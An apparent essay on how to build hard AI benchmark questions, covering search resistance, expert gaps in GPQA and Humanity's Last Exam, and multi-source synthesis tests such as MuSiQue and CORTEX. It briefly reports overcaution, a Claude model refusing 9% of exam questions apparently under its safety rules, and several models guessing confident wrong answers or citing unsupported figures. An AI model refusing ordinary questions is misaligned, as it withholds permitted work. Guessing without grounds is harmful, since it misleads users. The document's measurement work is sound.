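On SimpleQA with search, Lucy matched a model almost 400 times its size. The test measures almost nothing about how much a model knows, but it does seem to measure how well the model uses search tools. Jan-nano-128k, whose developers trained it to use such tools, scored 24 points higher than Qwen3-4B, which is the same size. The quality of the tools also matters. The *Jan-nano Technical Report* mentions that a repaired version of the search software might have pushed the score above 85%, and warns that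 different set-ups may affect the comparison with DeepSeek.

Search narrowed the accuracy gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA, but it appears to have widened the gaps between models in *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), the closest comparison from that year. The paper used different questions and had models check factual claims with and without search. Without search, the models' accuracy fell within a narrow range. Search raised it by 27.0 points for the least improved model and 42.1 points for the most improved.

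One likely reason is that some of the facts had changed, so models could find an old answer as well as a new one. The short previews on a results page, called snippets, can be out of date. When the open models answered sports questions from snippets alone, they gave an outdated answer in 53 of 262 cases (20%). When they cited a page they had opened, they did so in only one of 48 cases. The first-page standard doesn't account for this difficulty. A results page with a plausible wrong answer can be a bigger obstacle than one with no answer. The remedy is to open the linked pages, which is fair to expect of a model that searches.

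### Look-up questions with search switched off

An obvious reply to all this is that testers can simply turn search off, as they did when SimpleQA separated GPT-4o from GPT-4o mini.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent benchmark built on the same idea. It has 6,000 questions, which an AI agent wrote from authoritative sources, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8). A search would probably find the answer quickly, but the models get no tools. They are told to answer only if they are confident, because giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one.

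A second model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in those four groups, the two main measures are

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. It measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. In the first round of results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but hallucination rates of 81% and 64% respectively. Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy, 36%, but the best net score, 4.8, and was one of only three models to score above zero.

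Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become saturated, so scores on the two versions are not comparable. Most models score lower on the new set, but the best net score is now 54, which means that closed-book look-up questions also lose their difficulty over time, even when models cannot search.

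Models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives hallucination rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's next models guessed more. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, although GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it got right.

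Two models can have the same net score but very different error rates. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both have a net score of 46. Argon answers 48% of the questions correctly, so it is wrong on only about 2%. Fable 5.1 answers 68% correctly, so it must be wrong on about 22%, which is a hallucination rate of roughly 69% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The two tie because the net score gives right and wrong answers equal weight. If wrong answers counted double, Argon would score about 44 and Fable 5.1 about 24. Someone who checks every answer anyway would probably prefer Fable 5.1.

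The objection is right about closed-book tests. They measure memory and restraint, and it is fair to ask how much either matters once a model can search. Jackson and colleagues argue that knowledge still helps, because a model has to understand context and acronyms to search efficiently. Restraint clearly still varies. On FACTS Search, where every model could search, GPT-4.1 declined to answer 4% of the questions and Claude 4.1 Opus declined 27%. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet did answer, it was right 90% of the time, slightly more often than Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest overall score.

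### The same questions with a different search tool

Saying that a model was tested with "search on" is still too vague. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tested two models on the same questions about recent developments with each of three search tools.

| Model | OpenAI Web Search | Tavily | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1% | 41.0% | 36.1% |
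| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.4% | 40.3% | 31.9% |

Without search, GPT-5.4 scored 48.6%. OpenAI's search tool raised that score a great deal, but the other two tools lowered it. The smaller Qwen model improved with all three. GPT-5.4 led Qwen by 28 points with OpenAI's tool and by less than one point with Tavily. A tester who chose Tavily would conclude that these questions barely separate the two models.

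Giving every model the same search engine, as FACTS Search does with Brave, makes the comparison fairer, but scores may still depend on the engine. A model may do worse with an unfamiliar tool, as GPT-5.4 seems to have done. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) asks about events from a 90-day window so that models are less likely to know the answers from training. It also used one search service throughout, and warns that a model's apparent skill may partly reflect which pages that service covers.

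Search resistance therefore depends on the tools allowed. A question that GPT-5.4 fails with DuckDuckGo may be easy for it with OpenAI's search. A Gemini model failed the boxing question, but a teenager could answer it in an hour. A writer who claims that a question resists search should state who or what tried it, with which search tool, for how long and on what date.

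## Domain expertise

A question that nobody on Earth can answer passes the outsider standard, and so does a question with a wrong answer key. To show that a question tests expertise, its writer must also show that specialists get it right. An expert question is therefore one that specialists answer correctly and that able outsiders, given the web and plenty of time, do not. The difference between the two groups is the expert gap:

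expert gap = E − O,

where E is the share of specialists who answer correctly and O is the share of outsiders who do. A question with E = 90% and O = 10% tests expertise. One with E = 15% and O = 10% is just very hard, or broken, and one with E = 95% and O = 90% only looks specialised.

### How GPQA measured the gap

GPQA, the graduate-level science test, is unusual in having measured both numbers. Its questions are four-option multiple choice in biology, physics and chemistry, and six people worked on each one. A specialist wrote the question, and a second specialist in the same field answered it and commented on it. The writer could then revise it once before a third specialist tried it. Finally, three highly skilled people from other fields tried to answer it with access to the web.

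Non-experts often fail tests because they give up. GPQA offered them large bonuses for correct answers, and they spent over 35 minutes on each question on average, so their failures are evidence that the questions are hard.

The specialists agreed with the answer key 65% of the time and the outsiders 34%, a gap of 31 points. When the team read the specialists' comments on the answers that differed from the key, it found that in a quarter of these cases the specialist had admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting these as agreement raises the specialists' figure to 65 + 0.25 × 35, or about 74%, and the gap to 40 points. (Some of the other 26% are probably errors in the questions, which limit how high a meaningful score can go.)

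The outsiders did even worse than 34% suggests, because blind guessing scores 25%. If people who don't know an answer guess blindly, then a group that scores s knows a share

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

of the answers. That gives 12% for the outsiders and 53% for the specialists, or 65% after allowing for admitted slips.

Laboratories mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 questions. For each question, both specialists had to answer correctly, or one had to while the other made a demonstrable mistake. No more than one of the three outsiders could be right. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, a results page that also describes other tests, wrongly gives the 65% and 34% as scores on Diamond instead of the full collection. The outsiders can't have scored more than 33.3% on Diamond, because at most one in three answered each question correctly. The specialists'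 score on Diamond would also be a poor baseline, since the team picked questions on which they had done well, and a new group of specialists would probably score lower.

Three outsiders per question are enough to measure a gap across hundreds of questions, but they say little about any one of them. If each outsider has a chance p of answering correctly, the chance that at most one of three succeeds is

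(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)².

A question on which outsiders can only guess (p = 25%) passes 84% of the time. A question that half of outsiders could answer passes 50% of the time, and one that 70% could answer passes 22% of the time.

All this cost about $120,000, not counting the lead author's salary. Experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. A rough budget is two hours, or about $200, per question: 30 minutes to write it, 15 for each specialist's check and 20 for each outsider's attempt. The total comes to about $600 per question if only the 198 Diamond questions are counted. Recruitment was also difficult, because the people with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs and don't need the extra income.

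### Four things that pass for expertise

An expert gap shows that specialists have something outsiders lack, but not whether it is a rare fact, specialist vocabulary, a trained way of reasoning, or practical know-how that people seldom write down. The sample questions on *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the model-testing firm Vals AI, include something close to an example of each.

One sample question is which of four mitochondrial proteins is least likely to carry a mutation from a father to his children. Many people learn at school that mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, come almost entirely from the mother. Few people know that, of the four proteins, only NADH dehydrogenase 2 is encoded in the mitochondria's own DNA, but an outsider could find that out fairly quickly by looking up the four gene names. Humanity's Last Exam relies on much rarer facts. For example,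 Phan and colleagues include a question about how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

Vocabulary can make a simple question look advanced. Another GPQA sample describes two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds and asks which of four energy differences would make the states clearly distinguishable. Someone who knows no physics could answer it by logic. If a small difference is enough to tell two levels apart, a larger one is too, so if only one option is right, it has to be the largest, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts. A physicist would reach the same answer with the uncertainty principle. The energy of a state that lasts for a time τ is uncertain by about ħ/τ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For the shorter-lived state this is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only the largest option is bigger than that.

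Questions that require trained reasoning are different, because looking up the words doesn't help much. One question about a particle on a three-dimensional spring asks for the energy of its third excited state and how many independent states have this energy. The lowest energy is 3/2 ħω, where ω is the frequency of the spring, and each step up adds ħω, so the third excited state has energy 9/2 ħω. The number of states equals the number of ways to share three units of energy among three directions. All three units can go in one direction (3 ways), two in one direction and one in another (6 ways), or one in each (1 way), making 10. A physics student does this in a minute or two. An outsider can find every definition online and still not realise that they need to count the ways to share the energy. Two of the wrong options also contain a formula from a different textbook problem, about a particle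 in a box.

One GPQA question tests practical know-how with a chemist who leaves the laboratory complaining, "my compounds are on top of each other." The chemist means that the compounds have similar polarities. Chemists check a mixture by letting it creep up a coated plate, and compounds of similar polarity travel about the same distance, so their spots overlap. Textbooks explain the method, but people mostly learn what the complaint means by working in a laboratory.

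A writer can find out which of these a question tests by giving an outsider different kinds of help. If one page from a reference work is enough, the question tests a rare fact. If a plain-language version with a glossary is enough, it tests vocabulary. If the outsider fails even with both, but a specialist can work out the answer from memory, it tests trained reasoning. If specialists who have done the work do better than specialists who have only read about it, it tests know-how.

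The distinction matters because the four are not equally hard for models. A model has been trained on far more reference works than any specialist has read, so vocabulary is almost no obstacle, and a search tool will supply many of the facts it lacks. A question can therefore be easy for models even when human specialists do much better on it than outsiders.

### Does GPQA test knowledge or reasoning?

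Critics argue that GPQA's design suggests it tests specialised knowledge rather than reasoning, although Anthropic, among others, has presented it as a reasoning test. The outsiders who tried the questions were clever, motivated and free to search the web, and presumably they could reason as well as the specialists, but they lacked knowledge of the field. On this view, a high score mostly shows that a model retrieves specialised knowledge better than a search engine does.

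That argument shows that reasoning alone isn't enough to do well on GPQA, but knowledge alone clearly isn't enough for some of the questions either. One organic chemistry question asks for the number of different products of a reaction, and the answer is 16. An organic chemist with a PhD commented that most colleagues would never have reached 16 without writing out all the structures, and perhaps not even then.

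Vals AI's results are better evidence because the firm tested several models both with and without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning has a model work through a problem at length before answering, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training.

| Model | GPQA Diamond, reasoning mode off | Reasoning mode on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.5% | 85.9% |
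| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 62.1% | 85.4% |

Most of the models tested with reasoning mode both on and off scored between 4 and 23 points higher with it on, although one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored five points lower. If GPQA only tested retrieval, the two columns should be nearly the same. The differences probably understate the value of reasoning, since Vals AI told every model to reason step by step, even with reasoning mode off. But thinking for longer can also help a model remember things, so some of the gain may come from better recall.

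The size of the models suggests the same thing. Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small by current standards, scored 88.9% on GPQA, ahead of GPT-5's 85.6%. Small models tend to do badly on rare facts, as GPT-4o mini did on SimpleQA, so Qwen should have done badly on GPQA if it consisted mainly of rare facts. GPQA seems to require textbook knowledge, which nearly every recent model has, and the ability to use it, which has accounted for the difference between models since about 2024.

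The benchmark no longer separates the best models. GPT-3.5 scored 31%, not much better than guessing, and the first GPT-4o scored 50%. By September 1, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%, and 26 models were above 90%. The tenth-best model was 2.3 points behind the leader, which is four or five questions out of 198. The standard error of a single score at that level is about 1.5 points, so the order of the top ten is mostly noise. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated and doesn't run it on new models.

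### The writing rules of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam mainly made sure that experts wrote its questions, whereas GPQA tested whether its questions needed an expert to answer them.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) strongly encouraged question writers to be PhD students or above, or to have at least five years' experience in a technical industry job. It had found during its own preparations that questions by undergraduates tended to be too easy for the models. Its rule of thumb for writers was that a question is probably too easy for current and future models if a randomly chosen undergraduate can understand it.

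To keep the questions fair, writers also had to avoid trick questions, use standard terms, include any necessary definitions in the question, and supply an answer that other experts in the field would accept. They had to write the questions themselves, though they could reuse unpublished ones from exams they had set. They could not submit questions about weapons or virology.

Demosthenes Patramanis, a philosophy lecturer at Oxford, wrote two of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. He said in Wadham College's *Wadham lecturer's questions part of Humanity's Last Exam for AI* (2025) that the aim was not to trick a model with weird phrasing. One question grew out of his doctoral research on Plato. No model he tried got it right, though some took what he called "a step in the right direction". On the other question, none of them even reasoned correctly.

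That is a sensible way to find a hard question, but it doesn't measure the gap between experts and non-experts. Phan and colleagues had reviewers read the questions, but nobody tested panels of specialists and outsiders on them, as GPQA did. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields, but doesn't show where the figure comes from. It may be roughly right, but it deserves less weight than GPQA's 65%, which came from people who took the test.

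Cost is the obvious reason for the omission. At GPQA's rough rate of $200 a question, writing and checking 2,500 questions in the same way would have cost about $500,000, which is as much as the exam's whole prize fund. Even with that money, the organisers probably couldn't have found enough specialists to make the measurements in fields that have only a few dozen worldwide.

### Easy questions in hard words

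The quantum-states question illustrates a weakness in the undergraduate rule. The rule depends on whether an undergraduate can understand the question, which a writer can prevent with vocabulary alone. A question can also be easy to understand but hard to answer. A schoolchild can understand Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

One critic with a background in mathematics used this kind of mismatch in a broader argument that the exam was probably easier than it looked. Part of the argument concerns the prizes, since ten out of every eleven were worth $500 rather than $5,000. A PhD student with a free evening could spend it on one superb question and perhaps win nothing, or submit several decent questions they already had. Most people would submit the questions they had, and the handful of serious contributors the critic knew had done so.

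The authorship rules also rewarded quantity. CAIS offered co-authorship to everyone with an accepted question and told writers that having more questions accepted would move their names higher in the list. However, CAIS also said it might award prizes for quality or novelty, and a question based on its writer's thesis can take that person little work and everyone else a great deal. Patramanis's question on Plato may be an example.

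The critic also argues that reviewers had too little time to judge difficulty. Phan and colleagues write that the instructions allowed three to five minutes a question and didn't require reviewers to check a solution fully if that would take more than five. In that time, even a specialist in a neighbouring area often can't tell whether a solution uses a routine technique or an ingenious one. It's much easier to see how much jargon the question contains, so reviewers would accept too many easy questions full of jargon and too few short, hard questions that look simple.

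Such an exam is also limited to questions with known answers, and much of the interesting work in a field is on problems that don't have one yet. The critic's example of an open problem is the maximum number of stable matchings in a market of size n. A matching between two groups, such as students and schools, is stable if no student and school would both rather have each other than what they've got. At the time of writing, mathematicians knew that this maximum grows at least as fast as 2.28ⁿ and no faster than 3.55ⁿ.

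This problem is hard to turn into an exam question. The writer can't ask for the best possible lower bound, because someone may find a better one than 2.28ⁿ, which would make the answer key wrong. Asking for a proof of an upper bound doesn't work either, because there may be many proofs and the marker needs one short answer. The writer could ask for an example that reaches 2.28ⁿ, but knowing the target makes the example much easier to find, so the question would test only the easy part of the problem.

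The critic concluded that the mathematics questions, 41% of the exam, were at about the level of tests for first- and second-year PhD students, and so similar to GPQA.

### How the scores rose

If that were right, models' scores on the exam should have risen about as fast as their scores on GPQA. When the exam launched in January 2025, Phan and colleagues reported scores between 3.3% and 9.4%. These were low partly because the organisers kept only questions that several models had already failed, so later scores are more informative.

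| Date | Model | Score on Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Best model at launch | 9.4% |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's Deep Research | 26.6% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 53% |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.4% |

The figures from February 2025 onwards come from Fortune (2025), Live Science, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* and Artificial Analysis, in that order. They aren't strictly comparable. Deep Research could search the web, took five to thirty minutes per task, and was tested on a version with more than 3,000 questions. The organisers later removed questions that were too easy to search for, which left the 2,500 that Scale AI describes.

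Claude Fable 5 scored 53% despite refusing 9% of the questions, apparently because of its safety rules, even though the question writers had been told to avoid weapons and virology. If refusals were marked wrong, it got about 58% of the rest right. Artificial Analysis lists its current leaders with a fallback, a second model that answers when the first refuses, so Claude Opus 5.5's 61.4% may include answers from another model.

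The jump to 26.6% within weeks fits the critic's argument fairly well. Deep Research had search and also ran on a better model than those tested at launch, so the two effects are hard to separate, but it answered roughly another sixth of the exam correctly. Those questions can't have been at the limit of human knowledge in any strong sense. Many were probably about rare facts, which the reviewers' instructions allowed.

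The results after that support the argument less well. Models took a year to gain the next 22 points. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, but they still hadn't by mid-February 2026. The comparison with GPQA is stronger evidence against the critic. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 93.4% on GPQA Diamond and 59.1% on Humanity's Last Exam. Guessing explains only a little of this gap. Every GPQA question is multiple choice, compared with 24% of the exam's, but correcting Fable 5.1's GPQA score for guessing lowers it only to 91%. The exam is therefore not just GPQA with more jargon.

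The remaining questions may not be deep. Some may have wrong answer keys, some depend on reading an image, and some may ask for facts too obscure for any model to have learned. The critic's claim was also mainly about mathematics, and a total score can hide much better results in one subject. Scores split by question type would be a fairer test.

A newer version of the exam makes such a split possible. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes HLE-Diamond as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning, with 272 that include an image. Artificial Analysis now uses it in its overall index of model ability and treats the original exam and GPQA Diamond as legacy tests. If the critic is right about jargon, models should do well on the reasoning half first, since those questions would be ordinary graduate exercises for a model that can handle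 the wording.

### Practical know-how

Neither GPQA nor Humanity's Last Exam contains much practical know-how, partly because of their format. Each question needs an answer key that somebody can check. A checker can look up a fact or redo a calculation, but there may be no document that covers what people learn at the bench or on a hospital ward. The only check then is whether other practitioners, asked independently, give the same answer. They often won't, because practices differ between laboratories and between hospitals.

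Benchmarks in medicine and law have replaced short questions with samples of real work. HealthBench Professional consists of 525 conversations with clinicians about consultations, writing and research. A marker grades the model's responses against rubrics that physicians wrote. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Work that meets every point of its rubric still scores zero if it contains a serious fabrication that the source documents don't support.

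In these tests, experts write the grading rubrics rather than answer the questions. Artificial Analysis ranks the models against each other but gives no scores for practising doctors or lawyers under the same rubrics. A model's 60% could be better or much worse than a good lawyer's score, and the expert gap can't be calculated without a measured expert score, E.

The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, including things that researchers tend to learn from colleagues. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%.

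An expert score of 22% would normally suggest broken questions, and some may be. The marking was also strict, since a virologist had to pick out every correct statement in a list to get any credit. But experts would also score low if their know-how is limited to the techniques they have used. A virologist who has never used a particular technique is almost an outsider on a question about it. To get a baseline for this kind of question, a writer needs to recruit people who have done the specific task, and a PhD in the right subject isn't enough to identify them.

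The model's 44% score counts against the idea that models lack know-how because nobody writes it down. People evidently write down more of it than they think, in methods sections, theses and forum posts asking why an experiment failed. A model can have read all of these, not just the few a working virologist has read. Questions that test this know-how are hard for a model only as long as the know-how is missing from the text it has read, and publishing a question with its answer adds the know-how to that text.

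## Synthesis across several sources

A question about a single published fact, however obscure, has a weakness: a model can learn or look up the answer from one page. A question can avoid this by requiring multi-source synthesis, which means that its answer depends on two or more documents and none of them contains it. Many questions that seem to require synthesis don't, so a writer has to test for it.

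### The document-removal test

To test a question, the writer starts with the evidence set, the smallest set of documents needed to reach the answer. The writer then removes one document at a time and checks whether anyone can still reach the answer. If so, that document isn't necessary.

Answering "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" requires one document that identifies Sam Nujoma as the first president and another that identifies Hifikepunye Pohamba as Nujoma's successor. A reader with only the first document can't name the successor, but a reader with only the second may guess Pohamba without knowing that Nujoma was the first president, because the document mentions no other successor.

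Because of such guesses, it is better to measure the effect of each removal:

value of document i = S − Sᵢ,

where S is the share of attempts that succeed with the whole evidence set and Sᵢ is the share that succeed without document i. The question needs document i if S is high and Sᵢ is no better than guessing. Removing the document that states the final answer nearly always ruins the attempt, so the other removals say more.

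The result also depends on what other information the model has. It may find the missing fact on another web page or remember it from training, so a writer should also test the question with no documents, and with search if the benchmark allows it.

### Four kinds of synthesis question

In a bridging question, the reader needs one answer to find the next. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" The reader has to find Thom Yorke's name before looking up his birthday. Some questions hide the intermediate step. *ConRAG* (2026) describes how the benchmark 2WikiMultihopQA turns "father of the father" into "paternal grandfather", so the wording doesn't mention the person in between.

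A comparison question asks about the same property of two things, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more basketball teams. But Yang and colleagues point out that "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" can be answered from the article on Iron Maiden alone. Asking instead whether the two bands come from the same country requires both articles, but a blind guess is right half the time.

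Aggregation questions require the reader to collect a fact about each of many items. A small example is the FACTS question that asks for the sum of three Olympic boxers' birth years. A sum is stricter than a count because skipping one birth year always makes the total wrong. If a question asks how many of thirty government ministers studied law, a reader who skips a minister who didn't study law still gets the right number. Aggregation questions also fail to test synthesis if someone has published a table with all the items in it.

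The fourth kind requires the reader to reconcile conflicting sources. Suppose a carmaker's annual report and a trade magazine give different sales figures because the magazine includes vans. If the question is how many cars the company sold, removing the magazine makes it easier. The reader needs both documents only if the question is about the disagreement, such as how many vans account for the difference.

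### How HotpotQA let readers skip a step

HotpotQA was an early large benchmark for this skill, with 112,779 questions. Yang and colleagues showed paid online workers paragraphs from two Wikipedia articles and asked them to write a question that required both. In the standard version of the test, a model receives those two paragraphs mixed with eight others on similar subjects.

The team knew that some questions would be too easy, so it set aside 18,089 questions, most of which needed only one paragraph to answer. It tested models only on questions that its own model had not answered correctly with high confidence. From its own reading, the team judged that 92% of the questions in the development set, which researchers use to try out their models, needed several steps.

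Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, in effect ran a removal test on people. They gave graduate students 200 bridging questions without one of the two necessary paragraphs, keeping the one that contained the answer. The students scored 82.1 on F1, which measures word overlap with the answer key from 0 to 100. This was about five points below the 87.4 scored by another group that had all ten paragraphs.

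A model that read each paragraph separately, and so could not connect any two of them, scored 67. The best published model at the time scored about 70.

Min and colleagues then examined 100 bridging questions by hand. Only 27 really needed both paragraphs, and another 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers. The rest allowed shortcuts of three kinds:

- In 35 questions, the other paragraphs were poor decoys. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve was set up to protect. Only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, the bonobo, and it gives the former name, pygmy chimpanzee.
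- In 26, part of the question was redundant. One asks which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company has one founder, so the reader can ignore the shipbuilding.
- Another 8 asked for a single fact, such as an album's release date.

The gap between 92% and 27% is probably due to what each team counted. Yang's team seems to have counted the steps a question describes, while Min's counted the steps a reader needed with those ten paragraphs at hand. The 27% also covers only bridging questions. Comparison questions were harder for the one-paragraph model, which did little better than chance on most of them.

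Better decoys had a limited effect. When Min's team chose paragraphs that fooled the one-paragraph model, its score fell from 67 to 47, but training on similar decoys raised it to 60. Searching all of Wikipedia lowered the score to 38, partly because the search was poor. With 500 retrieved paragraphs the model scored 39, and adding the two it needed raised that to 53, so a low score in this setting doesn't show that the shortcuts are gone.

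### MuSiQue and the connected chain

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) aims to build questions in which each step depends on the one before. It explains the problem of shortcuts with two probabilities, a model's chance p of getting any one step right and its chance r of getting the last step right without doing the others. Working through all k steps succeeds with probability at most pᵏ, while the shortcut succeeds with probability r. If p is 90% and there are four steps, working through them succeeds at most 66% of the time. If r is 70%, a model does better by skipping to the last step, and adding more steps won't make the question harder for it. A good question therefore needs r to be smaller than pᵏ.

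The team took single-step questions from five existing collections and joined two whenever the answer to one was a name that appeared in the other. It then deleted that name from the second question and trained a model to answer what was left. For example, "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" would become "Who succeeded?", with ten paragraphs to choose from. If the model could still find the answer, the team usually discarded the pair. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed this test. The first question also had to be hard to answer without its paragraph, and 74.5% of the first questions passed.

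The remaining pairs became 24,814 questions of two to four steps. Each comes with 20 paragraphs, and the decoys among them answer other questions in the same pool, so they look just as useful as the real evidence.

| Test questions | F1 of a model limited to one paragraph |
|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.8 |
| MuSiQue without the deletion filter | 59.2 |
| MuSiQue | 32.0 |

People scored 78.0 on MuSiQue, and the best model scored 49.8. The deletion filter evidently contributed a lot to the difficulty, but so did carefully dividing the questions between the training and test sets. A model that saw only the paragraphs, and never the question, scored 69.5 with a random division and 3.4 with the careful one.

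A second version of MuSiQue includes each question twice, once with all its evidence and once with the support for one step missing. A model gets no credit unless it identifies which copy can be answered. The one-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 on the ordinary test set to 2.3 on these pairs, and the best model's fell from 52.3 to 34.8.

Researchers still use MuSiQue. For example, *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested a model on MuSiQue's 2,417 answerable development questions in November 2026. But the filter tested only what 2021 models could do. A current model very likely remembers who succeeded Nujoma, and if it does, removing a document won't stop it from answering.

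*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a newer filter that accounts for answers recalled from memory. When making search questions for training, the developers kept a question only if a strong model without search failed it eight times out of eight and a model with search succeeded at least once in eight attempts. This doesn't completely rule out answering from memory, since a model that recalls the answer one time in ten will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. The filter also shows only that a model needs to search, not that it needs every document. For science questions, the developers also rejected any whose solution included a step that the final answer didn't depend on.

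### CORTEX

A model may fail a synthesis question because it couldn't find the documents or because it couldn't combine them, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. Gan, Guo and colleagues (*CORTEX*, June 2026) separated these causes by asking the same questions in four settings. They had GPT-5.4 write 917 questions (320 bridging and 597 comparison) from pairs of Chinese web documents on different subjects. Each question has its own pool of 6,000 documents to search.

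The first setting is closed-book. With one search, the model writes a single query and gets up to five passages back. With repeated search, it can make up to three searches and use what it has read to write the next query. In the last setting, it simply receives the two right documents. The results for the bridging questions were:

| Model | Closed-book | One search | Repeated search | Documents supplied |
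|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47.2% | 58.4% | 60.9% | 96.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.3% | 50.9% | 62.5% | 91.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.7% | 52.5% | 59.1% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.9% | 38.1% | 63.0% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30.9% | 44.0% | 54.1% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.3% | 41.3% | 52.2% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1% | 65.7% | 52.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.6% | 26.9% | 33.8% | 77.5% |

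The gain from closed-book to one search measures how much a single query adds to memory. GPT-4o gained almost nothing, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 38 points. The gain from one search to repeated search measures planning, or how well a model uses one result to look for the next. The gain from repeated search to supplied documents measures what the model lost by not finding the evidence, or by finding it among distractions. The remaining gap between the last column and 100% comes from failure to combine the two documents, plus any faults in the questions or the marking.

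GPT-5.4 loses 35 points in searching for the documents and only 4 in the steps that follow. The best models nearly always combine two documents correctly, so these questions are hard mainly because the documents are hard to find. Most models show the same pattern on comparison questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.1% on them with repeated search and 95.7% when given the documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception, scoring only 65.6% even when given both documents.

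Two models did worse when they could search more. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 65.7% to 52.5% on bridging questions and from 54.1% to 40.4% on comparisons. Gemini's drop is too large to be chance, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 41.9% to 41.0% on comparisons, a difference of about five questions out of 597 that could easily be chance.

On bridging questions, Gemini found at least one of the two right documents 38.4% of the time with a single search, but only 14.1% of the time with repeated search, counting all rounds together. Gan and colleagues suggest that the first query was already very good and that later ones brought in distracting material. The figures don't quite fit this explanation, because later searches can't undo a find from the first round. Gemini must have searched differently from the start when it was allowed several tries, or something went wrong in the set-up.

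The same figures raise doubts about the questions. With one search, GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one of the two right documents for 24.4% of the bridging questions yet answered 58.4% correctly, so it answered at least 34% without retrieving either document. It may have known the answers already, or other documents in the pool may have contained the same facts. Either way, those questions fail the removal test for GPT-5.4.

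GPT-5.4 both wrote the questions and judged the answers. About one question in ten contains a deliberate error, which the model being tested must point out to be marked correct.

### Long research answers

When a question requires more documents and some calculation, the difficulty may shift from finding the evidence to using it. *DeepWeb-Bench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 research tasks about particular industries. In each task, a model fills in a table by answering the same eight questions about each of eight companies or similar entities. Only one of the questions asks for a figure that a document states directly. Four require a calculation from several figures, two ask for a projection or a what-if estimate, and one tests what the model does when sources conflict or nobody has published the number.

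A rubric gives each of the 64 cells a mark of 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0. The reference answers cite 3.2 web pages per cell on average. If the right answer is "not available", any precise number scores zero. In one such cell, Qwen 3.6 Plus gave an exact figure from an anonymous blog and scored zero, while Claude Opus 4.7 answered that the company doesn't disclose the figure and got full marks.

GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 33.4%, and the weakest of the nine models scored 16.8%. Two people classified 500 of the failures. Among the four best models, 14% of failures came from not finding a publicly available source, 31% from finding the right figures but combining them wrongly, 22% from giving a precise number that the evidence didn't support, and 18% from what the paper calls "silent source choice". The other five models' failures were also mostly in the last three groups.

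One cell requires the gross profit per vehicle of BYD, the Chinese carmaker. The solution multiplies the revenue of the car business (602 billion yuan) by its profit margin (20.2%) and divides by 4.27 million vehicles, which gives about 28,500 yuan. GPT-5.5 found all three numbers but applied the margin to the whole company's revenue, 777 billion yuan, an error that more searching would not have fixed. The paper reports that the resulting answer was 34% too low, but by the paper's own figures it should be 29% too high.

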